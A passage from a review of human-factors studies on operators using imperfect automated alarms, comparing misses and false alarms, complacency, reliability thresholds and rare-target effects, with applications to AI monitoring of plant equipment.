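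*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) used a similar task and also tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots. Each pilot faced ten system failures. The miss-prone alarm missed three of them and gave one false alarm, which the researchers called 60% reliability. They told the pilots in advance that this alarm was imperfect and prone to misses. The table compares three of the four groups and omits the one whose alarm was prone to false alarms.

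| Group | Gaze on gauges | Gaze on camera image | Ground targets found | Failures detected while busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 13.0% | 50.0% | 89% | 92% |
| Perfect alarm | 5.7% | 58.7% | 82% | 100% |
| Miss-prone alarm | 18.6% | 45.5% | 61% | 58% |

The perfect alarm more than halved the time pilots spent looking at the gauges. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alarm. By Bayes' rule, the pilots with the miss-prone alarm could have looked less than the unaided pilots, because when an alarm that catches 70% of failures is silent, a failure is only about a third as likely as it would be with no alarm. They seem to have overreacted to the warning about misses.

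The extra looking did not help them detect more failures. The gaze figures come from quiet stretches of the flight, when every group detected every failure. When failures occurred while pilots were inspecting a target with the camera, the miss-prone group detected 58% of them, compared with 92% for the group without an alarm. The miss-prone group may have relied on the alarm once they were busy, but the gaze figures don't cover those moments.

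When the miss-prone alarm did sound, pilots looked at the gauges within 4.0 seconds on average, about as quickly as with the perfect alarm (4.5 seconds). They still trusted the alarm when it sounded, but no longer when it was silent, as Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance predicts. Pilots in all groups flew to their assigned destinations and reported on them about equally well. They protected the task they considered most important, and their search for extra targets suffered. In a plant, the work that suffers would be whatever the operator feels can wait.

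Each group had only about ten pilots, so the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The differences in targets found were only marginally significant (p = 0.10), and the p-values for gaze correspond to one-sided tests. The gaze shares for the four displays also add up to between 104% and 111%, although rescaling them doesn't change the pattern. Gaze also doesn't fully explain the results for targets, because pilots with the perfect alarm looked at the camera image more than the unaided pilots did but found slightly fewer targets.

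### Engine failures with four different alarms

*Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) tested four hit rates and tracked how people adapted over half an hour. The participants were 65 engineering students who had never used the simulator. Each student did three tasks at once and was told to treat them as equally important. They kept a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at the right level, and watched four engine gauges.

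In an engine failure, the pointer on one gauge jumped up or down by two units. The student had ten seconds to press the matching key. The gauge then reset itself, and the student got no notice of the failure.

Thirteen students had no alarm. Four other groups of thirteen had a red light that came on for 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of failures, depending on the group. The light gave no false alarms, but it did not show which gauge had failed. The researchers told the students that the alarm was imperfect without giving its hit rate. Each student faced 48 failures in three ten-minute blocks.

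| Alarm's hit rate | Failures the alarm missed, per student | Joint detection | Tracking error, first block | Tracking error, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | 73.2% | 132 | 125 |
| 68.75% | 15 | 90.7% | 118 | 127 |
| 75% | 12 | 92.5% | 136 | 127 |
| 87.5% | 6 | 93.3% | 145 | 128 |
| 93.75% | 3 | 95.8% | 138 | 130 |

Joint detection is the share of failures that the student or the alarm detected. All four alarms improved it significantly. Even the worst alarm reduced undetected failures from about 13 per student to between four and five. Joint detection rose with the hit rate, but the differences among the four alarm groups were not statistically significant.

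The students' eye movements were much as the drone studies would suggest. The groups with the two best alarms looked at the gauges least, and this hardly changed over the session. The group with the worst alarm looked at them more and more, until it looked at them as much as the group with no alarm. This increase occurred only while the red light was off. While it was on, all the groups looked at the gauges a little less as the session went on.

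The extra attention came mainly from the joystick task. In the group with the worst alarm, tracking error rose by 8% between the first and last blocks, while in every other group it fell by 5% to 12%. The worst-alarm group had started with the lowest error, so it ended level with the others. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that these students concentrated on the joystick at first and turned to the gauges once they realised how much the alarm missed. A lasting difference in skill could explain why they started well, but not why they got worse. The groups did not differ significantly on the fuel task.

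Better alarms freed attention, but the students who had them tracked no better than the group without an alarm. The researchers suspect the students were already tracking as well as they could. A plant that installs an alarm to give operators time for other work should therefore measure whether that work improves.

After the second block, the students estimated their alarm's reliability. The average estimates were 67%, 72%, 80% and 87%, from the worst alarm to the best. They were about right for the two worst alarms but too low for the two best. This agrees with *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), which concludes from earlier research that people depend more on automation when it is more reliable, but less than its reliability warrants.

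Students could form these estimates only because the alarms failed so often. The worst alarm missed a failure every two minutes, and a student watching the gauges would see a displaced pointer with no red light. Plant operators encounter far too few misses to learn this way.

The experiment was also short. Onnasch and colleagues warn that people may not be able to keep up this extra monitoring for long, and that exhaustion could eventually make their performance collapse. They consider their results more relevant to work such as factory quality inspection, where miss-prone systems are in use, and do not apply them to high-risk work such as aviation, where designers set alarms to avoid misses.

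### What share of the alarm's misses did the students catch?

Joint detection mixes the alarm's work with the student's. What matters for reliance is the catch rate, the share of the alarm's misses that the person detected unprompted. Onnasch and colleagues do not give catch rates. The following calculation is not theirs, but it uses their figures:

catch rate = (joint detection − hit rate) / (1 − hit rate)

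For the worst alarm, this gives (90.7 − 68.75) / 31.25, or about 70%.

| Alarm's hit rate | Misses caught, per student | Catch rate | Catch rate if students ignored 2% of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 10.5 of 15 | 70% | 75% |
| 75% | 8.4 of 12 | 70% | 76% |
| 87.5% | 2.8 of 6 | 46% | 60% |
| 93.75% | 1.0 of 3 | 33% | 63% |

Students with the two worst alarms caught the failures their alarm missed almost as often as unaided students caught failures in general (73%). In effect, they still did nearly all the monitoring themselves, with the alarm as a second check. That explains how a poor alarm could raise the combined detection rate of student and alarm to 91% without freeing any of the student's attention.

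With the two best alarms, students appear to have caught the events the alarm missed at a rate at least a third below the unaided rate of 73%. If they had matched that rate, students and alarm together would have detected 97% and 98% of events, instead of 93% and 96%. These figures are what one would expect from complacency, researchers' term for checking less than an alarm's error rate and the stakes warrant.

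They are weak evidence, though. The calculation assumes that every alert counted as a detection. If students failed to respond to just 2% of alerts, and those failures counted as undetected, the catch rates would be those in the last column and most of the decline would disappear. The numbers are also small. The thirteen students with the best alarm met 39 misses in total and, by this calculation, caught 13. Even if each miss were an independent test, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 20% to 50%. The four groups also did not differ significantly in joint detection, so chance could account for some of the pattern.

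Students with the best alarm let about two failures through, fewer than any other group, because the alarm missed so few. Their lower catch rate therefore doesn't make the better alarm a worse choice.

### Is an alarm below 70% reliability worse than none?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon published a review that many researchers still cite for a minimum standard. They collected experiments that compared people using an imperfect alarm with people doing the same task unaided. In all of them, participants could see the raw data and either knew or had learned that the alarm made errors. Onnasch and colleagues count 22 studies, while Rein and colleagues count 16 that met the criteria, with a total of 35 comparisons.

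Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the alarm, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few more extreme results scored 2 or −2. They fitted a straight line to the scores, and it rose with the alarm's reliability, crossing zero at 70%. Below that, an alarm was more likely to hurt performance than help it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) still cites a critical threshold of 70–75%.

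An alarm that misses events could be worse than no alarm, because operators don't consistently ignore it. The drone pilots with the miss-prone alarm watched the gauges more than they would have without it, and their other work suffered. When people are busy, they may also keep relying on a poor alarm to save effort for other tasks, and then they miss the events it misses.

The worst alarm in the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, at 68.75%, was just below the proposed limit of about 70%, yet students who used it detected 91% of failures, compared with 73% for students who had no alarm. Their tracking error started 14 points lower than the unaided group's and ended a negligible 2 points higher. Onnasch and colleagues still regard the result as support for that limit, because the alarm did not reduce the attention students had to give the gauges. Where a missed failure could cause an accident,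 most plants would surely accept an alarm that improves detection without saving attention. The test is not decisive, though, because 68.75% is within the review's margin of error, which Rein and colleagues give as 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues re-examined the question using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They left out studies from the 2007 review that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work, added newer ones, and measured the size of each difference instead of only whether it was significant. Their line crossed zero at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. All the comparisons in which the alarm made performance worse came from two studies by one research group, one of them Dixon and Wickens's drone experiments. Without those two studies, there would have been no crossover point.

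They also found no reliable relationship between the hit rate alone and the benefit of an alarm (r = 0.18, p = 0.35). Their data include several aids that caught about the same share of events and made few or no false alarms, with very different results:

- Certified air traffic controllers whose aid had a hit rate of 67% did about as well as without it (0.07 standard deviations better).
- For pilots in a helicopter task, an aid with a hit rate of 70% made no difference on one measure and improved another by 0.97 standard deviations.
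- In the drone experiments, a hit rate of 67% went with the losses of 0.43 and 0.68 standard deviations.

So an alarm that catches about 70% of events can help, harm or make no difference, and the other demands on the operator may matter as much as the alarm.

The 70% figure is even less useful for rare hazards, because Wickens and Dixon defined reliability as the share of all occasions on which the alarm was right, including those on which it was correctly silent. By that definition, the alarm in the 10,000-hour example is 95% reliable. With the highest threshold, it is 99.8% reliable, even though it misses seven hazards in ten. Both settings would easily pass the 70% test. To find out whether an alarm is worth having, a plant would need to compare how operators perform with and without it, including on their other work.

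## Why do operators overlook events that a reliable alarm has missed?

Operators seem less likely to catch a hazard the alarm has missed when the alarm rarely misses any. In a study of students by Onnasch and colleagues, the estimated share of missed hazards that participants caught fell from about 70% with the two worst alarms to 33% with the best, though the evidence was weak. Experiments with automation that almost never fails give better evidence that people are bad at catching rare failures.

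Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. Participants' trust in the automation fell if they caught its errors and rose if they did not. An earlier experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) let the automation fail only once, which is closer to how real equipment behaves than a failure every few minutes.

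Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several automated displays for failures, and varied the automation's reliability up to 99.7%. As reliability rose, participants trusted the automation more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also got worse with experience and was worse on displays that took more thought to read. Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported more trust in automation monitored it less well, in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same two studies.

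Not every experiment shows this decline. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people watch several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants detected the automation's errors about equally well at all three levels. They may have formed one opinion of the whole set because they watched all the displays together, and an operator with several AI monitors of different quality could easily do the same. Participants also overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms, and they did worse when busier.

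### Complacency

The usual explanation is complacency. Most definitions of complacency require both that operators check too little and that they perform worse as a result, as Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) note in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence. Forty people did four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while the automation handled system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. For some participants, the automation's hit rate stayed constant, either high or low. For the others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant hit rate were detecting far fewer of the automation's failures than people with a changing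 one. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) report that participants detected more than 70% of malfunctions when they monitored without automation.

The experiment mainly compared automation whose hit rate stayed constant with automation whose hit rate changed, and some people in the constant condition had automation that was always poor. The comparison therefore shows that people stop looking when the automation's performance never changes. It is often cited as proof that reliable automation makes people complacent, which is a slightly different claim. Merritt and colleagues do describe another study that varied reliability and found, as expected, that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people working without it.

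Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to monitor the automation. These people detected its failures very efficiently, whatever its hit rate. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people overlooked them only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. For this reason, Merritt and colleagues describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones.

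Eye-tracking studies support that description, finding that people who miss the automation's errors look at the raw data less than those who catch them. Yet when two research teams put the automated display in the centre of the screen, people overlooked failures even with the evidence in front of them.

The same shift of attention happens outside the laboratory. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had been testing Autopilot in 2016. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits," wrote McNeill, who had been busy with emails and calls.

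### Events that an aid did not announce

Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system. One form is the omission error, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. To show that the automation causes these errors, an experimenter has to compare how people respond to the same events with and without it.

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes such a comparison, apparently the experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. Over 67 minutes, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. It announced 88 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six. Skitka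 told these students that the aid could make both kinds of error but that the map and gauges were always right.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 not announced | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with wrong instructions | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 in the last column is inferred from the total, and it makes sense because people without an aid can't follow wrong instructions from one. For the unannounced events, any response counted as correct because it showed that the student had noticed the event.

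Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six works out to 59%. In a second experiment, 144 students, all with the aid, overlooked an average of 1.85 of six events.

The aid still improved performance overall. It added about 11 correct responses on events it announced correctly, but lost about two on events it did not announce and four on events with wrong instructions. That trade-off is worthwhile if all events matter equally, but it may not be in a plant, where one of the two extra misses might be the cracked bearing.

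The students overlooked events, but not because they thought the aid was perfect. Afterwards they estimated that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Those who felt it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to overlook more events (r = 0.44). It is less clear whether opinions of the aid's reliability mattered, because Skitka's table and text contradict each other on this point.

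Skitka concludes that the aid itself caused the omission errors. But students with the aid also had to notice events without help far less often. They had to do so six times, or about once every 11 minutes, while students without the aid had to do so 100 times, or once every 40 seconds. The lower frequency could explain some of the difference in omission errors even if nobody relied on the aid.

### Rare targets

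People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without automation. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

A game in which players look for illegal items produced a much larger difference. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 rarest items, which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff, who studied the data, thinks that players learn how often each item appears and put less effort into looking for the rare ones. However, the common and rare items were different objects, so players may also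 have been less familiar with how the rare ones looked.

A good AI alarm leaves the operator with this kind of search because few hazards remain in the hours when the alarm is silent. In the 10,000-hour example, the chance of a hazard in a silent hour is 1 in 4,700 (0.02%), far below the 0.15% that defined the rarest items in the game. An operator who looks through hundreds of normal vibration trends will probably spend less time on each and expect to find nothing.

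Some misses in the laboratory are only slips. People who answer "no target" hundreds of times start to answer too quickly, and they can catch their mistakes if the experimenter lets them correct their last answer. An operator who misses a slowly failing bearing may also have another chance to notice it an hour later.

If rarity is the cause, operators' opinion of the alarm doesn't matter, and people with no alarm should do just as badly when they face equally few events. To test this, Skitka's experiment would have needed a third group with no aid and only the six events to notice. If that group had also overlooked 2.44 of them on average, the omission errors could not have been attributed to the aid.

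### Wandering minds

Parasuraman and colleagues' participants did well when monitoring was their only task, but their sessions lasted half an hour. An operator on a quiet night shift has little to do for many hours. In the studies Gouraud and colleagues review, people's minds wandered from the task between 24% and 60% of the time, and more often when the task was easy, long or monotonous.

Gouraud and colleagues describe the most direct evidence about automation, a study in which Casner and Schooler interrupted pilots at set moments during a simulated approach to ask what they were thinking about. When more was automated and the system needed no action from them, pilots were more likely to be thinking about unrelated matters, though they could have used the time to plan the rest of the flight. This doesn't show that they overlooked hazards as a result.

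Operators who only watch may also lose situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and think ahead. When Endsley and Rodgers had air traffic controllers passively watch recorded traffic, the controllers were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. A compressor operator might likewise notice that a bearing is slightly warm but forget that the load was reduced an hour ago, which should have cooled it.

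Incident reports are weaker evidence. Mosier and colleagues searched a NASA database of aviation incident reports for cases of suspected over-reliance on automation and judged that 77% of those cases involved a probable failure of vigilance. Because they selected cases for suspected over-reliance, they were likely to find inattention in most of them. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether complacency causes mind wandering or results from it.

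### When it is reasonable to check less

These explanations all treat a missed event as a failure of attention, but Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that it need not be one. A person who supervises several machines can't look at all of them at once and should look least often at the most reliable ones. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a machine fails. To show complacency, an experimenter must therefore show that the person checked less often than the best strategy requires. Merritt and colleagues note that it is circular to infer complacency from an overlooked failure, because complacency is supposed to explain why the person overlooked it.

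In the compressor example, an operator who follows the best strategy stops looking once the risk has fallen from 1 in 4,700 to 1 in 20,000, and will catch about 76% of the hazards that the alarm missed. The table below gives the results of the same calculation for the other alarm settings.

| Alarm's hit rate | Best time to spend looking | Best operator's catch rate | Hazards missed by both, of 10 |
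|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 13 minutes | 93% | 0.5 |
| 56% | 11 minutes | 89% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 7 minutes | 76% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 1 minute | 20% | 0.4 |

The operator's catch rate falls from 93% to 20%, a steeper fall than Onnasch and colleagues found among students, although the operator makes no mistake in any row. We should therefore expect a sensible operator with a good alarm to have a falling catch rate, and the fall by itself is not evidence of complacency.

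Rational checking explains Skitka's results less well. The students believed that the aid missed about one event in five, so they had good reason to keep checking the gauges. If they had been saving their attention for other work, they should have tracked better with the joystick than the students without an aid, but the difference was not significant. They also reported as much effort as the students without an aid. But Skitka assigned no value to a missed event or to accurate tracking, so nobody can calculate how often the students should have checked.

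Moray also disliked the word "complacency" because it suggests that operators are at fault, when the problem often lies in the automated tool. If operators already check as often as is worthwhile, telling them to be more vigilant will either have no effect or take time away from something more important.

### How an aid can mislead people who are paying attention

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that an aid can cause misses even among people who neither trust it nor neglect their work. They had studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays), which an expert reads to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Earlier studies had found that the software either helped on average or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some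 cases and increased some readers' errors on others. The increases could occur even when readers said they mistrusted the software.

One possible cause is lack of time. The software marks many harmless areas, and readers feel they have to explain each mark before dismissing it, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. In a control room, an operator checking a series of false alarms on one machine has less time to look at the trends from the others. The operator may then miss a hazard on a machine whose alarm is silent, even without taking the silence to mean that the machine is safe.

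Readers may also demand stronger evidence before acting on features the software has not marked, because its marks lead to extra recalls and a screening programme can recall only so many women. They could miss fewer cancers overall and still miss some they would have caught alone. Others may postpone judgement on a borderline feature until they see whether the software marks it. In both cases the reader has seen the feature and decided not to act on it, so looking more often would not help.

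Readers can also treat the absence of marks as evidence that an area is healthy, which the designers did not intend. The marks were only meant to draw attention to an area, so the procedure forbade readers to change a decision from "recall" to "no recall" after seeing them. Alberdi and colleagues think people sometimes do so anyway.

Researchers found signs that readers depended more on the software when a cancer was hard to detect, even if the readers did not trust it. This is worrying because the software is also likely to miss the hard cases. Similarly, whatever makes the cracked bearing's vibration hard to judge also keeps the alarm silent.

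Alberdi and colleagues accept that some reliance is rational. Most unmarked areas are healthy, so a reader who learns this from experience has good reason to search them less thoroughly. They argue that designers who blame complacency alone will choose the wrong remedy. For example, a designer might make readers record a provisional decision before they see the marks. Readers would then find it harder to rely on the absence of a mark, but they would be under more time pressure and might still become stricter.

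The evidence supports the list of causes better than it supports their relative importance. Alberdi and colleagues drew the list from their own study and earlier research, call it incomplete, and expect the importance of each cause to vary between tools, users and cases. Reading mammograms also differs from supervising a plant, because the reader has to examine and decide on every image, while an operator can go an hour without an alarm and make no decision.

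### What would separate these explanations

Counting overlooked events can't distinguish between the explanations, because all of them predict more overlooked events. An experimenter would also have to record how often people check the raw data while the alarm is silent, and what they do when they look directly at a hazard.

| Explanation | Checks during silence | When the operator looks at the hazard |
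|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Fewer than the best strategy requires | Usually recognises it |
| Rational checking | As many as the best strategy requires | Usually recognises it |
| Rarity | Often too short | Often overlooks it, even with no alarm installed |
| Mind wandering | May look normal | Does not take it in |
| Stricter standard of evidence | May look normal | Notices it but decides not to act |

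To calculate the best strategy, the experimenter has to set a penalty for each missed event, each check and each error in the other tasks, and tell participants what the penalties are. Adding a group that has no alarm and faces only the events that the alarm misses would show how much of the effect comes from those events being rare. Asking participants questions right after each overlooked event would help distinguish those who did not notice it from those who noticed it but thought it unimportant.

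In eye-tracking data from Sibley and colleagues, participants who caught the automation's errors looked at the centre feed for longer and returned to it more often than those who did not. More checking therefore went with better detection, as both complacency and rational checking predict. The data don't show whether the people who overlooked the miss had checked too little, or had checked a sensible amount and been unlucky.

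Questionnaires give less direct evidence, because people who say they would check automation may not do so when they are busy. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online about their attitudes to monitoring automation and then how often they would monitor it in several imaginary situations. People with more complacent attitudes said they would monitor it less often (r = −0.42).

Research from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to have compared people's checking with the best strategy either. The closest recent work looks at whether people notice when an aid gets worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid was initially right either 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5%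 or 10% without announcement, through extra misses or extra false alarms, and participants could report that it had failed.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* measured how much reliability an aid had to lose before half of the participants reported a failure. People were more likely to report a failure when the loss was larger and when they had seen more trials. When the loss was small or absent, they reported failures less often if the aid had started at 90% reliability than if it had started at 75%. This could be complacency, with people watching a good aid less closely, or people may report that the 75% aid has failed simply because it makes a mistake in one of every four trials. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often each person checked the screens for themselves.

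## Are missed targets worse than false alarms?

One miss usually does more harm than one false alarm, so designers tend to choose low alert thresholds. But both kinds of error also change how operators respond when the alarm later sounds or stays silent, and false alarms may affect those responses more because operators see so many of them. The most important measure for a plant is the number of joint misses, which are hazards that the alarm and the operator together fail to respond to, including those the alarm signaled but the operator ignored.

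An alarm that misses more hazards can therefore lead to fewer joint misses. In the 10,000-hour example, the setting that catches 95% of hazards misses an average of 0.5 in ten, and the setting that catches 80% misses two. The more sensitive setting also gives 2,000 false alarms instead of 500. If operators start ignoring one true alert in five because of these false alarms, joint misses at that setting rise from 0.5 to 2.4. The less sensitive alarm would then be safer, with two joint misses, as long as operators still acted on all its alerts.

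### Meyer's prediction and a test of it

If operators respond as rationally as Meyer's analysis assumes, false alarms should reduce only compliance (acting on alerts), and misses should reduce only reliance (trusting that silence means no hazard). An alarm that never misses a hazard is a good test of this, because operators can always trust its silence, however many false alarms it gives.

Dixon and colleagues tested the prediction with 32 students, who steered a drifting ball with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to combine the positions of a bar and a needle and compare the result with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. At the end of each trial, a green or red flash showed whether the student had responded correctly.

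One group had no aid. For the other groups, a synthesized voice announced failures. The perfect aid announced all 40 failures and gave no false alarms. The miss-prone aid announced only eight of the 40 and also gave no false alarms. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 but gave 32 false alarms. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

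| Aid | Discriminability (d′) of student with aid | Response time to failures | Response time after a true alert | Tracking error before any alert or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – | 131 |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 98 |
| Miss-prone | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 182 |
| False-alarm-prone | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 243 |

The table reverses the first two tracking errors given in the technical report's text. The text also describes the perfect aid as an improvement, which makes sense only if the two figures were swapped.

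Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were significantly worse at telling failures from normal states than those with the miss-prone aid, and worse than those with no aid. The miss-prone group did not differ significantly from the unaided group. Misses did not reduce compliance, as Meyer's analysis predicts. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students responded as fast as they did to the perfect aid.

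False alarms slowed responses to true alerts, as expected, but contrary to the prediction, they also seem to have weakened reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it had no reason to watch the gauge when there was no alert. Yet in trials without a failure or an alert, they steered significantly worse than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they were looking at the gauge.

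The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready to judge the next alert, not because they doubted the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that the students then took more time to decide, not less. They also suggest that the number of alerts distracted people, or that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and make an aid seem unreliable in general.

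The published response rates also give a rough count of joint misses. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid failed to respond to 7% of the 40 failures, or about 2.8 per student. Students with the miss-prone aid failed to respond to 5% of the 32 failures that their aid missed and to none of the other eight, or about 1.6 per student. They also made fewer false responses, about 7 compared with 12 for the false-alarm-prone group. So students did better on both measures with the miss-prone aid, although each group had only seven or eight students and the difference in joint misses is only about one failure per student.

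The miss-prone group caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, but the conditions made these failures unusually easy to catch. The students knew that the aid missed failures, and it missed four out of five. When the aid was silent, there was a 44% chance of a failure, compared with 0.02% in the 10,000-hour example. The needle also stayed out of range for at least 18 seconds if nobody responded. These students had good reason to keep watching the gauge much as if they had no aid. Operators whose alarm rarely misses a hazard have much less reason to watch, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many misses they would catch.

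### Why false alarms might weaken trust in silence

The earlier experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested whether false alarms also affect how people respond to an all-clear, and whether misses also affect how they respond to an alarm. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red (alarm) or green (all-clear) cue that was sometimes wrong. A green cue made students demand more evidence before reporting a target when the PPV was 95%, but had no significant effect when the PPV was 75%, even though the green cue was equally trustworthy in both cases (an NPV of 90%). Lowering the NPV from 95% to 75% did not significantly weaken compliance with the red cue.

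The greater visibility of false alarms can't easily explain this result, because both kinds of cue appeared on the screen and the students learned after every image whether they had been right. The researchers suggest that people especially fear overlooking a target, so reliance weakens whenever they have any reason to doubt the aid. Compliance and reliance would then be separate but related forms of trust. However, each group had only 15 students, so the study could have failed to detect a small effect of misses on compliance.

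Supporters of this explanation also cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey as evidence that people are especially sensitive to misses. Lowering the NPV from 98% to 93% weakened reliance by about 25%, and it took a larger drop in the PPV, from 90% to 70%, to weaken compliance as much. But odds are a better measure here than percentage points. The drop in NPV multiplied the odds that silence was wrong by 3.7, and the drop in PPV multiplied the odds that an alert was wrong by 3.9, so people were about equally sensitive to both errors.

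Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, asked whether perceived danger changes the effects of misses and false alarms. They gave 72 students a similar search task, but let them look at an image again for three seconds before answering. Students lost 2 points for a second look, earned 10 for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. Half believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, while the others believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

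Students with a miss-prone aid mainly rechecked images the aid had labelled target-free, whichever story they had heard. Those with a false-alarm-prone aid often rechecked images with either label in the cancer version, but rechecked little in the tissue version. False alarms may therefore weaken reliance mainly when a mistake seems dangerous, as it would in a plant. This reading is tentative because the statistical test for that combination of effects was not significant. Students whose aid had an equal PPV and NPV also rechecked "no target" images more, which fits a general fear of overlooking something.

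Other evidence goes against a general difference between misses and false alarms. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, had people screen simulated baggage alone or with an aid prone to either misses or false alarms. People reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one. But the study found no general tendency for false alarms to harm response times or accuracy more than misses did.

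### Pilots who did better with more false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Dixon and colleagues. Student pilots did a steering task while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. An imperfect alert helped them spot these conflicts. Twelve pilots used an alert with a higher threshold, and in a second experiment twelve others used one with a lower threshold. The table shows the simple on-off version of each alert.

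| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts announced / missed | 36 / 10 | 42 / 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| PPV | 78% | 72% |
| NPV | 71% | 82% |
| Pilots' discriminability (d′), all versions | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Pilots' tracking error, all versions | 274 | 245 |

With the lower threshold, pilots were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes, and they also steered better. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better steering to greater reliance on the alerts, since pilots with fewer misses to worry about could spend less time watching the traffic display. They conclude that the findings support a low threshold.

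The "miss-prone" alert, which had the higher threshold, made as many false alarms as misses. More importantly, the lower threshold reduced the PPV, the share of alerts that were true, by only six percentage points, to nearly 75%. The PPV of the false-alarm-prone aid in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues was 56%. Pilots who received six extra false alarms therefore had little reason to trust alerts less, and they had six fewer misses to catch. The difference in PPV between the two experiments may be why their results differ on which error is worse.

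The large gain in discriminability is harder to explain, because the alert itself was only slightly better in the second experiment. Wickens and Colcombe, who consider the gain partly unexplained, suggest that pilots waited longer and saw more of each conflict develop, but average response times did not differ significantly between the experiments. Each experiment also used different pilots, which could account for some of the difference.

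The paper's results section also reports high reliance on the on-off alert with the lower threshold, but its discussion reports lower reliance in the same experiment. In Colcombe's dissertation, which Wickens supervised, aids with higher false-alarm rates made people steer worse and remember less accurately. So even closely related findings conflict on whether extra false alarms help or hurt an operator's other tasks.

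Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their conclusion to much lower thresholds. They note that when conflicts are rare, the PPV may fall well below 50%, and the small loss of compliance they observed could become much larger.

### When people stop responding to alerts

Psychologists call this loss of compliance the cry-wolf effect, and it varies from person to person. Some people match their response rate to the PPV, for example by acting on about 60% of alerts when about 60% are true. Others act on nearly all alerts or on nearly none.

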